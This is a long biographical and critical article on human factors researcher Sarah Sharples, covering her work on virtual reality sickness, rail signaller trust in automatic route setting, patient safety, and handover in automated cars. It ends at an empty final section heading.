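# Sarah Sharples: human factors professor and former chief scientific adviser to the UK Department for Transport

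## Training in human factors and doctoral research on virtual reality

Sarah Sharples is a British specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with technology and how to design technology around them. She trained at the University of Nottingham and taught there for more than two decades, then spent four years as chief scientific adviser to the Department for Transport, the UK ministry responsible for roads, railways and aviation. She started her present job on 22 September 2025, according to the University of Manchester's *Getting to know Sarah Sharples, Vice-President and Dean of FSE* (2025). Her main posts:

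- From October 1998: lecturer in human factors at Nottingham, later associate professor and reader
- From 2012: Professor of Human Factors, Nottingham
- 2015–16: President of the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), the discipline's UK professional body
- 2015–18: Associate Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research and Knowledge Exchange (Engineering), Nottingham
- 2018–21: Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Equality, Diversity and Inclusion and People, Nottingham
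- July 2021 to autumn 2025: Chief Scientific Adviser, Department for Transport, on secondment from Nottingham
- Since 22 September 2025: Vice-President and Dean of the Faculty of Science and Engineering, University of Manchester

The October 1998 start date comes from *Sarah Sharples*, an entry in The Org's online people directory. If the date is right, she was already lecturing while she finished her doctorate.

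### What human factors studies

Human factors and ergonomics are two names for one field. The University of Manchester's *New Vice-President and Dean appointed* (2025) describes it as a science that uses knowledge of human capabilities and limitations to design systems for performance, wellbeing and safety. The field covers the office chairs most people associate with ergonomics, as well as the layout of a drug chart, the sound of an alarm and the length of a night shift. The engineer Ella-Mae Hubbard adds trust and mental health to the list in *Dr Ella-Mae Hubbard*, a Loughborough University profile for school-leavers. She also points out that it isn't enough for a thing to work if nobody wants to use it.

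Sharples uses some terms from the psychological side of human factors throughout her work. One is *mental workload*, the demand a task places on a person's attention and thinking. A driver who turns the radio down to look for a house number is reducing their mental workload. Too little workload can be as bad as too much. On an empty motorway at night, a driver has almost nothing to do and their attention drifts.

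*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. For example, a driver sees a football roll out between two parked cars, infers that a child is close behind, and brakes before any child appears.

A *mental model* is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. For example, many people turn the thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm a cold house faster because they think it works like a tap, where turning it further increases the flow. With an ordinary on-off boiler, the thermostat only switches the heating on or off, so the house warms at the same rate and then gets too hot.

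Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, discussed ideas closely related to all of these, mostly under other names, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper on industrial control rooms. The paper begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. The operator may have little support for doing these tasks, which in practice usually consist of watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

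Taking over is hard because manual skills decay without practice. A once-expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran processes by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, but operators don't have that time in an emergency. Deeper knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people build it by acting and seeing what happens, and they mostly don't retain theory taught only in a classroom. These problems matter when something unusual is happening and the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

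Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for no more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An automatic alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Computers that make decisions pose a worse problem. If a computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more information than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them.

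Satellite navigation is an everyday example of this. A driver who has followed spoken directions for ten years gets little practice at reading maps or remembering routes. When the signal drops in an unfamiliar city, the driver has to navigate unaided where it is hardest to do so.

As practical remedies, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that idea sounds laughable, paying for simulator practice. She also recommended building automatic systems that fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the most spending on training, which is awkward for any firm that buys automation to save on staff.

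The paper reports no new experiment and argues from other people's studies, mainly of process plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. It has held up well. Some thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined three domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It also found new ones in cloud computing, where cheap resources tempt developers to bypass company procedures and the resulting systems can be less dependable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the discipline itself in a similar way, arguing that human factors specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to control, although few of their usual solutions would work without people's ability to adapt.

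### Three degrees and a supervisor

Sharples came to human factors through psychology, which she studied for her first degree at Nottingham. In the *Ergonomist*'s *Q&A* (2011), a one-page magazine interview from her time as an associate professor, she said that ergonomics was the part of the degree she had enjoyed most. She stayed at Nottingham for a master's and a doctorate. The master's is the least well documented degree, but biographical summaries list her subjects as psychology, human factors and engineering, which suggests that it was in human factors if the list follows the order of her degrees. She completed the doctorate in 1999, and The Org gives its subject as "Human Factors and Engineering".

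In the same interview she named John Wilson, Professor of Human Factors at Nottingham, as her greatest professional influence, and described him as mentor, supervisor and respected critic. According to the author note on *Books by John R. Wilson*, a page on the bookseller Wob's site, he was a chartered psychologist and a chartered engineer, edited the journal *Applied Ergonomics*, and worked part time for many years as a specialist at Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure. Wilson co-authored her virtual reality papers and then much of her rail research, and he was president of the professional institute five years before she was.

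In 2011, Sharples also complained that human factors needed more validated, predictive models to support design. Such models would let designers forecast how people will cope with a system before anyone builds it. Her doctoral subject illustrated the gap, since nobody could reliably forecast who would feel ill in a headset.

Sharples published as Sarah Nichols until about 2003, and the University of Nottingham's list of publications includes a 2006 paper by "Sharples (née Nichols)". Her papers as Nichols are mostly about virtual reality, but they also include some early studies of railway control and a 2000 paper on single-disc floor cleaners.

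### Virtual reality induced symptoms and effects

A virtual reality headset puts a small screen in front of each eye and redraws the scene as the wearer's head turns. In the 1990s the screens were coarse and the redrawing was slow. Some people felt sick after wearing a headset, while others had headaches, sore eyes or dizziness, or were unsteady on their feet. The usual explanation is that the eyes signal that the body is moving while the balance organs of the inner ear signal that it is still. Some researchers thought the sickness could hold the technology back. *Keeping simulator sickness down* (2018), from Digital Catapult, a British technology innovation centre, quotes warnings to that effect by Frank Biocca in 1992 and by Eugenia Kolasinski in a 1996 doctoral thesis.

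Sharples wrote her thesis, *Virtual Reality Induced Symptoms and Effects (VRISE)* (1999), on this subject. The Nottingham group coined the term. Pilots had been getting sick in flight simulators for decades, and passengers on ships for much longer, but Cobb, Nichols and colleagues (1999) argued in *Virtual Reality-Induced Symptoms and Effects (VRISE)* that the causes in virtual reality differ enough from those in simulators and transport to justify a new term. The word "effects" also extends the subject beyond sickness to changes, such as unsteadiness, that a person may not notice.

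The thesis subtitle lists "methodological" issues before theoretical ones, and measurement was a large part of the problem. The standard tool was the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire, which Robert Kennedy and colleagues published in 1993, based on data from US Navy flight simulators. The person rates sixteen symptoms from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The ratings go into three groups: nausea, oculomotor symptoms (such as eye strain and headache) and disorientation. The researcher adds the three group sums and multiplies the result by 3.74 to get the total score.

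Someone who comes out of a headset with slight nausea and slight eye strain would score about 11.2. Eye strain counts once, under oculomotor symptoms, and nausea counts twice, under nausea and disorientation, so each of the three sums is 1 and the total is 3 × 3.74. Someone with a slight headache would score 3.74 before even putting the headset on, so researchers ask about symptoms before and after the session and look at the change.

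Posture tests were meant to provide a more objective measure than people's own reports. In *Static posture tests for the assessment of postural instability*, Cobb and Nichols (1998) had forty healthy people stand wearing a headset for 20 minutes in an interactive virtual environment that restricted their movement. Before and after, they recorded each person's posture in a normal stance and in the tandem Romberg, a heel-to-toe stance whose narrow base of support makes small losses of balance easier to detect. They also tested whether the people who swayed more reported feeling worse.

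Both methods are prone to error. Asking people about nausea before a session can lead them to expect it. People get better at holding an awkward stance with practice, which can hide a loss of balance. Those who feel worst also tend to take the headset off first, so the most susceptible people get the least exposure. Opinions of virtual reality may affect the answers too, and in 1998 Nichols published a separate questionnaire on attitudes towards it.

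In the 1999 paper, published in the journal *Presence*, Sue Cobb, Nichols, Amanda Ramsey and Wilson, all of Nottingham's manufacturing engineering department, brought together nine experiments with 148 participants. Many of the effects they found were fairly minor and short-lived, but for 5% of participants they were serious and, in the researchers' words, "irritating for a considerable percentage more". That 5% is about seven people, and with a sample of 148 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2% to 9%. Even 2% would matter to a firm that wanted to train its whole workforce in headsets, and the researchers discussed the implications for industrial use as well as for equipment design.

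*Health and safety implications of virtual reality* (Nichols and Patel, 2002) reviewed about ten years of papers, during which the field had moved from speculation and anecdote to experiments. Despite better equipment, some participants were still having health and safety problems.

Sharples, Cobb, Amanda Moody and Wilson examined whether the headset itself caused the symptoms in a 2008 paper in the journal *Displays*, also titled *Virtual reality induced symptoms and effects (VRISE)*. They ran three experiments across four kinds of display: a headset, a desktop monitor, a projection screen and a "reality theatre" (a room with a very large screen). They also compared light rooms with dark ones, and people who steered themselves through the virtual world with people who only watched.

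Between 60% and 70% of participants who used the headset, the projection screen or the theatre had more symptoms after the session than before it. The headset produced more nausea than the desktop monitor, and more symptoms of all three types than the theatre. Lighting made no difference. Passive viewers felt worse than those in control. According to the paper, the most notable result was how much the scores varied, both between people and within the same person.

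That variability is a reason to be careful with the 60–70% figure. It includes everyone with "more symptoms than before", even a slight headache, not just people who became ill, so it is consistent with the 5% with serious effects in 1999. The data may also be older than the publication date. In 1999 Nichols gave a conference paper on VRISE in "four different virtual reality display conditions", which sounds like at least part of the same work.

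The hardware used in both Nottingham papers is now outdated, but virtual reality still makes people sick. *Methods for the Reduction and Prevention of Virtual Reality Sickness* (2023), a thesis from Griffith University in Australia, describes the sickness as something most users will experience. Stephen Palmisano, Robert Allison and Juno Kim, in a collection edited by Stanney, Lawson and Oman (2021), trace it to differences between where the wearer's head is and where the headset draws it.

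## Research on how rail signallers work with automation

Railway control was one of Sharples's main subjects as she rose from lecturer to professor at the University of Nottingham. The university's case study of the research's influence on industry, *Advances and Applications in Rail Human Factors*, lists her as "Professor of Human Factors, UoN 1999-present", although she did not become a professor until 2012.

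### Nottingham's work for Network Rail

Sharples belonged to the Human Factors Research Group, part of Nottingham's school of mechanical, materials and manufacturing engineering. The university's rail research began in 1998, and she led it with John Wilson. It included a £1.5 million programme with Network Rail, and most of the researchers worked inside the company as adjunct employees. Eight of them joined its staff from 2008 onwards.

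Much of the early work was on measuring mental workload. The Operational Demand Evaluation Checklist counts the features of a signaller's area that create work, such as signals and level crossings, and ranks each as high, medium or low. The Integrated Workload Scale collects signallers' own ratings of how busy they are. Mike Carey, head of ergonomics at Network Rail, wrote in 2013 that every resignalling project since 2007, about 180 in all, had used the Nottingham tools. The university had an interest in presenting its influence well, but 180 projects is still wide use. The university's case study gives no figures on whether signallers' jobs became more manageable.

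Network Rail also wanted more automation. Around 2010 it planned to replace about 800 signal boxes with 15 control centres, so each signaller would look after far more railway. Wilson and Sharples supervised Nora Balfe's doctorate on the subject. Her thesis, *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010), drew on three years of full-time work at Network Rail's headquarters and 89 visits to signal boxes. Most of the group's later papers on signalling automation were based on that thesis, with Balfe as first author and Sharples as a co-author.

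### How Automatic Route Setting works

Signallers decide which way each train goes, and which goes first when two need the same track. They once did this with levers, then with buttons on a panel, and since the 1980s many have worked at screens. Sharples, Millen and colleagues examined that change, which also made signallers more remote, in *The Impact of Automation in Rail Signalling Operations* (2011).

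Automatic Route Setting (ARS) arrived with the screens. Liverpool Street in London had it first, around 1989, and 11 signalling centres used it by 2010. It works like this:

1. Each day ARS downloads the timetable for its area. Codes in the timetable give the route and times of every train.
2. When a train enters the area, ARS finds its timetable entry and sets the route ahead of it. If even one code is missing, ARS does not recognise the train. The train's number then shows in pink on the screen, and the signaller has to route it by hand.
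3. ARS compares all the trains in the area and looks for conflicts, where two trains need the same stretch of track or need lines that cross.
4. If two conflicting trains want to go at the same time, ARS calculates a weighted delay from their priority, how late they are and where they are due to go next. It then sets the route that should cause the least delay.

ARS repeats the calculation every ten seconds and acts on the result at once, so it has no plan to show the signaller in advance. A signaller can query it about a particular train, but the answer may be out of date almost immediately. One signaller told Balfe that ARS had reported it was holding a freight train for another service, but 30 seconds later ARS set the freight train's route.

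A separate safety system, the interlocking, blocks any route that would put trains in danger, so a poor decision by ARS delays trains but doesn't cause a collision.

Suppose a heavy freight train is 40 minutes late and reaches a junction at the same time as a punctual express on a crossing line. The signaller has seen ARS favour very late trains before and expects it to send the freight train first. That would delay the express by six minutes, enough to fail the industry's punctuality measure, which penalised arrivals five or more minutes late. Sending the express first would make the freight train 43 minutes late instead of 40. ARS is older than the punctuality measure and takes no account of it.

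So the signaller sets the route for the express before ARS can act, and never finds out whether ARS would have made the wrong choice. The interlocking keeps the freight train waiting until the express is clear, and then ARS can route it as usual.

On one of the training-style interview tapes that Balfe analysed, a signaller described express trains braking everywhere while a late freight train crossed in front of them. Signallers can stop automatic route setting (ARS) by placing an electronic "reminder" on a signal. Reminders exist to protect blocked track, including track where people are working, and one signaller worried that colleagues were getting used to removing them just to keep trains moving.

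### Ten interviews and a simulator

*Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (Balfe, Wilson and colleagues, 2012), on which Sharples was third author, reported in-depth interviews with ten users of ARS. The thesis gives a fuller account of ten interviews, eight with working signallers and two with former signallers who had managed automated centres. Most of them liked ARS, with reservations. It saved them a lot of repetitive route setting, but they had to keep guessing what it would do, and one called it "predictably unpredictable".

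The exception was a signaller at a centre where nobody had paid to program ARS to resolve conflicts. ARS there just followed the timetable, and he found it very predictable. He is only one signaller, but his case suggests that conflict resolution, the cleverest part of ARS, made it hard to work with.

Training did little to help, because the nine-week course for new signallers did not cover ARS. They learned what they could about it from colleagues. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that operators would lose their intuitive understanding of a process once it was automated, and many of these signallers had never had ARS properly explained to them.

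Balfe drew up twelve principles for automation from earlier research and used them to make recommendations for signalling, mainly to give signallers better feedback and easier ways to direct the system. Other researchers used the principles published in 2012. *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?* compares them with what rail staff need from software for replanning trains and crews when services break down.

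The interviews left some doubt about whether ARS reduced workload overall. Signallers said it made normal running easier, but several found it a burden during disruption, when they had to keep stopping it from setting routes. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested this on a simulator with experienced signallers, who worked with ARS, with a simpler system that sent trains along preset paths, and by hand.

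Perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, during both normal running and disruption. Performance also varied least between signallers when they used ARS. These results were more favourable to ARS than the interviews were, although a simulator scenario can't include every kind of problem signallers face. The researchers also thought the simpler system could provide much of the benefit, potentially at lower cost.

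### Trust at four signalling centres

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts an automated system and what the system can do. A signaller who trusts automatic route setting (ARS) too much may let it block a junction, while too little trust leaves the signaller doing work that ARS could have done. ARS handles punctual trains well and disruption badly, so a signaller with well-calibrated trust relies on it more when trains are running on time.

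Most earlier evidence on trust in automation came from laboratory experiments, many of which used a simulated pasteurisation plant. These experiments consistently found that trust depended on how reliable and competent the automation was. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) looked at whether the same was true of experienced people doing their real jobs.

They observed 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS, at eight workstations in four centres. According to the thesis, the centres were York, Liverpool Street, Ashford and Tyneside. They observed each workstation three times, always in the late afternoon so that the traffic would be similar. Three of the men happened to be on duty for two of the 24 observations.

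Each observation lasted 90 minutes, and the observer recorded what the signaller was doing every five seconds. That comes to 1,080 entries per session.

| Activity | What counted | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watching the screens and doing nothing else | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time | Anything unrelated to signalling, such as chatting, reading a newspaper or making tea | 22% | 4–66% |
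| Planning | Looking up timetables and delays | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | Using the trackerball or keyboard to set routes or direct ARS | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | Telephone calls and talk about current traffic | 8% | 0.4–21% |

A sixth code covered level-crossing cameras, which only the Tyneside signallers had. On average, a signaller watched the screens for about 43 minutes and intervened for eight minutes. No signaller left the workstation for more than 2 minutes 55 seconds.

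The signallers also watched in short bursts, averaging 13 seconds when they sat up and watched actively and 27 seconds when they leaned back and watched passively. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display may matter less in a job where people keep switching between tasks. Signallers often intervened straight after leaning back, so they were evidently still taking in the screens.

After the session, each man rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The researchers compared the signallers who spent the most time monitoring, intervening or being quiet at their workstation with those who spent the least. They left out repeat questionnaires and two disrupted sessions, leaving a sample of 19.

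They found no differences in trust between high and low monitors. For intervention, they compared eight low interveners with five high interveners and found significant differences on seven statements. The low interveners were more likely to say that they:

- understood how ARS works (t = 2.85)
- understood why it makes its decisions (t = 2.78)
- trusted it overall (t = 2.48)
- could rely on it to function as it should (t = 2.43)

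The other three statements concerned feedback, predictability and faith in ARS. (The t value compares the gap between two groups with the spread of answers inside them. With 13 people, a value above about 2.2 is significant at the usual 5% level.) The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three statements about competence. Signallers with more quiet time were more likely to find ARS easy to understand and to believe it was right when they were unsure.

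Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding, rather than reliability or competence, was the main difference between signallers who intervened a lot and those who didn't. They suggested that trust in real safety-critical automation may differ fundamentally from trust in a laboratory system.

### How well the conclusion holds up

The numbers are small for such a broad claim. With 19 statements and three activities, the researchers had 57 possible comparisons, about three of which would be significant by chance alone. They found nine, more than chance would usually produce, but the statements overlap heavily, and none of the nine would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

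The evidence for ranking understanding above reliability is weaker still. The strongest statement about understanding had a t value of 2.85, compared with 2.43 for the strongest about reliability. With five people in one group, that gap could easily be noise, and the researchers did not test it. One signaller also chose not to use ARS during his session, and the paper does not list him among the exclusions. It seems likely that he was in the high-intervention group, since he set every route by hand. If so, he was one of its five members.

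According to Balfe, signallers also gave the questionnaire statement "I understand how ARS works" an average of 4.10 out of 5. Yet six of the 21 disagreed that ARS would always make the same decision in the same circumstances, although a program following fixed rules will do so. In the separate interviews, most signallers had only a vague idea of how ARS resolved conflicts, so the groups may have differed more in confidence than in knowledge.

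Even if the link is real, cause and effect could be reversed, because people who leave ARS on see what it does and learn from it. Signallers in Edinburgh at first preferred to work without ARS, but managers insisted that they use it. They gradually became better at working with it and seemed to prefer it, although improvements to its programming probably helped too.

Intervention is also an imperfect sign of distrust. One signaller said he avoided stepping in because any resulting delay would count against him. Another sometimes switched ARS off at quiet weekends because he was bored. In the observations, one signaller intervened at very different rates on two days at the same workstation, although trains ran smoothly on both days and his trust in ARS is unlikely to have changed that much.

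Reliability may also have mattered less than in the laboratory because it varied less. Laboratory researchers can make automation fail as often as they like, but ARS has to be highly reliable everywhere, so its reliability could explain little of the difference between signallers. On competence, for example, every signaller agreed that ARS performs well in normal conditions, so that statement could not have separated the groups.

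This is only part of the explanation, because answers about whether ARS was always available varied about as much as answers about understanding. But the study can't show how signallers would react to an ARS that kept breaking down. Quite possibly, signallers need a reliable system first, and understanding matters once they have one.

The data were not new in 2018 either. The same observations appear in the 2010 thesis, and *Structured observations of automation use*, by Balfe, Wilson and colleagues, described the same method of coding signallers' activity every five seconds. The 2018 paper is still valuable because few researchers have watched experts use established automation at work. The interviews also support its practical advice to explain the system better and improve the system's feedback. The claim that real-world trust is a different kind of thing needs a larger study.

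More recent work on trust puts more weight on people's understanding of a system, while still treating the system's competence as important. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on trust in people, automation and AI in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*. They found that early models of trust in automation concentrated on performance, while work on AI has added the system's apparent intentions and the ethics of what it does. They call for more transparent and explainable systems, much as Balfe did for signalling.

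However, Li and colleagues also describe trust as a way to bridge the gap when people don't fully understand a complicated system. But the signallers who reported less understanding also reported less trust, possibly because a signaller who doesn't understand ARS can set the route by hand, while many users of complex technology have no such alternative. The review also points out that questionnaires miss how trust changes over time, a limitation that applies to the single questionnaire given at the end of a shift's observation.

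### Hospitals, smart speakers and a textbook

Sharples also worked on healthcare and everyday technology. She co-wrote *A survey-based cross-sectional study of doctors' expectations* (2015), which asked medical students and doctors what skills they needed in hospitals at night and at weekends. They ranked prioritising tasks first. For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Martin Porcheron, Joel Fischer, Stuart Reeves and Sharples placed Amazon Echo smart speakers in families' homes for a month and recorded their use. They argued that people work their commands to the speaker into conversations with each other, and that talking to it is not really a conversation.

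She and Wilson edited the fourth edition of *Evaluation of Human Work* (2015), a textbook on methods for studying people at work. It is "the leading ergonomics/human factors text", according to her author biography on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.

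## University leadership, the ergonomics presidency and evidence to Parliament

In 2015, alongside her professorship, Sharples became President of the CIEHF and, at Nottingham, Associate Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research and Knowledge Exchange in the Faculty of Engineering. Universities use "knowledge exchange" to mean work with companies, government and other outside bodies. The faculty had 800 staff in six departments and more than 4,000 students, according to the University of Nottingham's *Professor Sarah Sharples to be new Pro Vice-Chancellor* (2018). Its research ranged from electric power to positioning technologies. One of the groups she oversaw, led by Gary Burnett, studied how people would interact with future cars.

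Her Nottingham staff profile also lists two national posts. From 2018 to 2021 she sat on the Council of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which distributes public money for research. From 2016 to 2021 she was a non-executive director of the Transport Systems Catapult (later the Connected Places Catapult), one of a group of centres that bring companies and academics together to develop new technology. A non-executive director sits on the board but doesn't run the organisation day to day.

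### President of a newly chartered institute

The CIEHF sets and promotes professional standards for ergonomists. It began in 1949 as the Ergonomics Research Society and had long wanted a Royal Charter, which would give ergonomists the same status as accountants, architects and civil engineers. The Queen approved one in May 2014, about a year before Sharples became president.

A Royal Charter is a very old way of turning an organisation into a legal entity. Haslam (2015) explained in *The granting of a Royal Charter* that new ones are rare. To receive one, a professional body has to be financially sound and cover a field that no other body covers, and at least 75% of its corporate members should have a degree-level qualification. The charter also let members apply for the title of Chartered Ergonomist and Human Factors Specialist, which Sharples holds.

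As president she worked hard to explain the field to outsiders. She led *The Human Connection*, a free collection of 29 case studies that the institute published in April 2016. They included armoured vehicle design, railway workload and the care of newborn babies. Sharples hoped the collection would help government, industry, research funders and regulators understand the range and value of the discipline, according to *Improving lives, business and society with 'The Human Connection'* (2016), an article in the health and safety magazine SHP. Because the profession selected its own successes, the collection is good evidence of the discipline's range but not of how often such projects work. Ian Randle, the managing director of a human factors consultancy, succeeded her as president that month.

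### The patient safety address

On 13 October 2015 Sharples spoke on patient safety to the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee, a forum for parliamentarians and scientists. In hospitals, "human factors" had come to mean mainly how staff talk to each other in the operating theatre. Surgical teams had adopted a safety checklist, pioneered by the American surgeon Atul Gawande, that prompts them to confirm details and discuss the operation. In *Human Factors and Patient Safety*, Sharples (2015) called the checklist valuable if the whole team used it diligently, but she wanted hospitals to pay as much attention to equipment design.

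Her starkest example was Wayne Jowett, a patient who died after someone injected a drug meant only for the bloodstream into his spinal fluid. Lock-and-key connectors can make that mistake physically impossible, because a syringe for one route will not fit the equipment for the other. Hospitals had found them hard to introduce, and a design that protects adults may not suit children, who need much smaller volumes of a drug.

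Sharples compared the problem to drivers putting the wrong fuel in their cars. If petrol and diesel nozzles had completely different shapes, thousands of drivers a year would avoid an expensive repair, but somebody would have to change the pumps and the cars.

She also described infusion devices, which feed drugs into a patient at a set rate. Researchers on CHI+MED, a project led by University College London, had found a huge variety of them, often on the same ward and sometimes attached to the same patient. A nurse might set the rate on one device by pressing a single button several times, and on the next by pressing a combination of buttons. Having both is dangerous, even though each might pass a usability test by itself. The mix is usually the result of purchasing decisions and tight budgets, so retraining the nurse solves only part of the problem.

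A more positive example was a birthing pool designed by a team under Sue Hignett of Loughborough University. The team considered the positions a mother might take during labour and the comfort of the midwife who has to lean over and examine her.

Sharples asked for four things:

- less emphasis on finding a "root cause" or a "human error", and more on understanding the good practice that keeps a system safe
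- action after investigations, with money to spread the lessons
- better use of the data that hospitals now collect about patients and clinical work
- attention to the whole system, including porters, cleaners, maintenance engineers and the people who buy equipment

The equipment examples support her argument well, but the part about data is less convincing. She suggested that physiological monitoring could show how busy clinical staff were and help managers plan staffing. She didn't discuss whether nurses would accept it or what else a manager might do with the readings.

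### Handover and the Lords inquiry

A year later, on 22 November 2016, Sharples returned to Parliament to give evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into connected and autonomous vehicles. The committee questioned her alongside Natasha Merat, a human factors professor at the University of Leeds, and Andy Graham, a consultant on connected vehicles (cars that exchange data with each other and with the road network).

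The motor industry grades cars from level 0, with no automation, to level 5. The argument was mostly about the upper levels:

- **Level 2:** the car handles some of the driving, such as speed and lane-keeping, but the driver has to supervise it constantly.
- **Level 3:** the car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver has to take over when it can't cope.
- **Level 4:** the car needs no human driver within certain limits, such as a fixed route.
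- **Level 5:** the car can drive itself anywhere.

A level 3 car depends on handover, the moment when an automated vehicle passes control back to a human driver. Sharples considered handover in terms of mental workload and situation awareness, much as she had with signalling. She recommended Bainbridge's 1983 paper to the peers, and the chairman asked her to send him the reference.

In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2016), Lord Mair, an engineer, asks what research has found about handover between car and driver. Sharples describes a "very small-scale study" that Burnett had led that summer. Participants used a driving simulator on five consecutive days, treating each session as a 30-minute motorway commute and switching on the automation after two or three minutes. They quickly came to trust it and began reading emails, adjusting their seats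 to watch films and putting on their reading glasses. On the fourth day, the car gave them a few seconds to take over. They panicked a bit and grabbed the controls, with no time to take their glasses off.

*Design Implications of Drivers’ Engagement with Secondary Activities During Highly-Automated Driving*, by Large, Burnett and colleagues, almost certainly describes the same study, although it credits a Loughborough postgraduate project, whereas Sharples spoke of internal funding. The researchers invited six drivers aged 29 to 55 to bring whatever they would want to use on a highly automated journey. The drivers sat in an Audi TT surrounded by a curved screen. A tablet beside them showed a "health bar" for the automation, which went from green through amber to red.

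On ordinary days the car warned the driver 60 seconds before they had to take over, and again five seconds before. That was enough time to put everything away and sit up. On the fourth day, about 20 minutes into the drive, the simulator produced heavy fog. The health bar dropped into the red, an alarm sounded, and the driver had only five seconds to take over, in which a car at 70 miles per hour covers more than 150 metres.

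Two drivers, one reading an article and the other watching a film, didn't notice the health bar falling and learned of the problem only from the alarm. Another had seen the weather change and moved a laptop to the passenger seat to be ready, but kept watching the film.

Some drivers needed reading glasses for their tasks. The paper describes an older participant who found a safe place for a laptop within the five seconds but wore the glasses for the rest of the journey. The driver later insisted that the glasses had come off, but the video showed the driver still wearing them.

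After the emergency, two of the five drivers who returned on the last day trusted the car less because it had failed to cope, while the other three trusted it more because it had recognised its own limits. If that pattern holds more widely, a car that hands over control sensibly could encourage some drivers to pay even less attention.

Six volunteers are far too few to establish that, and the study had other limits. The drivers were in no danger of a real crash, and because the simulator didn't move, reading made them less queasy than it might on a real road. They had been invited to bring films and magazines, so they were likely to use them. Because every driver had the same five seconds in the emergency, the study can't show how much time would have been enough. Sharples acknowledged to the committee that the set-up was "slightly artificial" and used the study to argue for more research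 on how long a handover should take and what the car should tell the driver beforehand.

In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues describe a later, larger version of the study, in which 49 drivers also drove a simulated commute on five days in a row. The distraction seen in the first six drivers appeared in this group too. According to the RAC Foundation's *The future of autonomous driving requires support for driver*, 80% commonly used their smartphones while the car drove itself, and a quarter read a book or newspaper at least once in the week.

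### Simulators, driving tests and pedestrians

Lord Mair pointed out that all this had happened in a simulator, and asked about trials with real cars. Sharples wanted both simulator studies and full-scale trials. Simulators let researchers study dangerous situations safely, and they have good "relative validity", meaning they reliably compare designs even if the absolute numbers would differ on a road. But only full-scale trials show how a technology fits into ordinary life. Her example was Pokémon Go, the phone game that people had played while wandering around towns that summer. Nottingham researchers had tested similar games in real streets ten years earlier and seen many of the same issues.

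She also cited encouraging early data on public attitudes from a driverless vehicle demonstration by the Transport Systems Catapult. She had told the committee at the start that she sat on its board.

Lord Hennessy doubted that people who love their cars would ever adapt, and asked whether human nature would have to change. Sharples agreed that some people would always want their own car, as she had found in earlier research on car sharing. But she pointed out that drivers had taken to satellite navigation very quickly, and that the iPad had been on sale for only six years. She said she tells her students that "humans are fallible but humans are brilliant". They adapt well, but designers still have to allow for what they can't do.

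Another problem was keeping up skills that people seldom use. Sharples thought drivers would still need to prove they could control a car, even a fully automated one, in case they had to take over. She suggested that the driving test should also cover what different kinds of automated car can and can't do, much as pilots learn each model of aircraft. People who passed decades ago might need a refresher. Her own first car had a choke, a manual control for the fuel mixture, which taught her something about the engine every time she used it. Modern cars give drivers fewer such clues, so drivers have poorer mental models of how their cars work.

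Merat agreed about skills, saying that she relies on the parking sensors in her own car and has to remind herself to look when she drives her mother's, which has none. She placed more of the responsibility on manufacturers. Each had its own way of switching automation on and off, and she wanted common standards.

In her evidence, Sharples said she understood that Volvo planned to make its automated cars look like any others because it feared people would behave irresponsibly around them. This surprised her. She thought pedestrians deserved more credit and should have the information to judge for themselves, perhaps from lights on the front of the car. They would need some help because automated cars would probably brake more gently than human drivers, and electric cars make less noise.

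But Merat had just described a trial on a seafront in Sardinia, where a driverless vehicle stopped for two men standing in its way. They looked at it and carried on chatting. It couldn't ask them to move, so it waited. The men were not being reckless, but the story partly supports Volvo's worry, since people who know that a car will always stop have little reason to get out of its way.

Sharples reminded the peers that not everyone has a smartphone and that even getting online was difficult in poorer parts of Nottingham. A transport service that people can only book through an app would leave out this group, whom the other two witnesses did not mention. In a Catapult study she cited, the keenest adopters of new transport were city people who already used smartphones and public transport.

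Merat and Graham were more sceptical about the technology itself. Merat avoided the word "autonomous", which she thought gave the public a false impression, and said some of her colleagues did not expect level 5 until 2075. Carmakers all wanted to know how long a driver needs to take back control, but she said the answer depended on the situation and the speed of the car.

Graham pointed out that nobody knew whether handovers would happen regularly or once in a hundred years. He also thought they undermined the case for buying such a car, because automation would most help people who can't drive, such as children and some elderly people, and a car that may hand back control is no use to them.

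He had also worked out that people drive about 600 million miles on British motorways for every death, so an automated car would have to do at least that well before it improved safety. A fleet would have to cover about 1.8 billion motorway miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was as safe as human drivers.

### What the committee adopted

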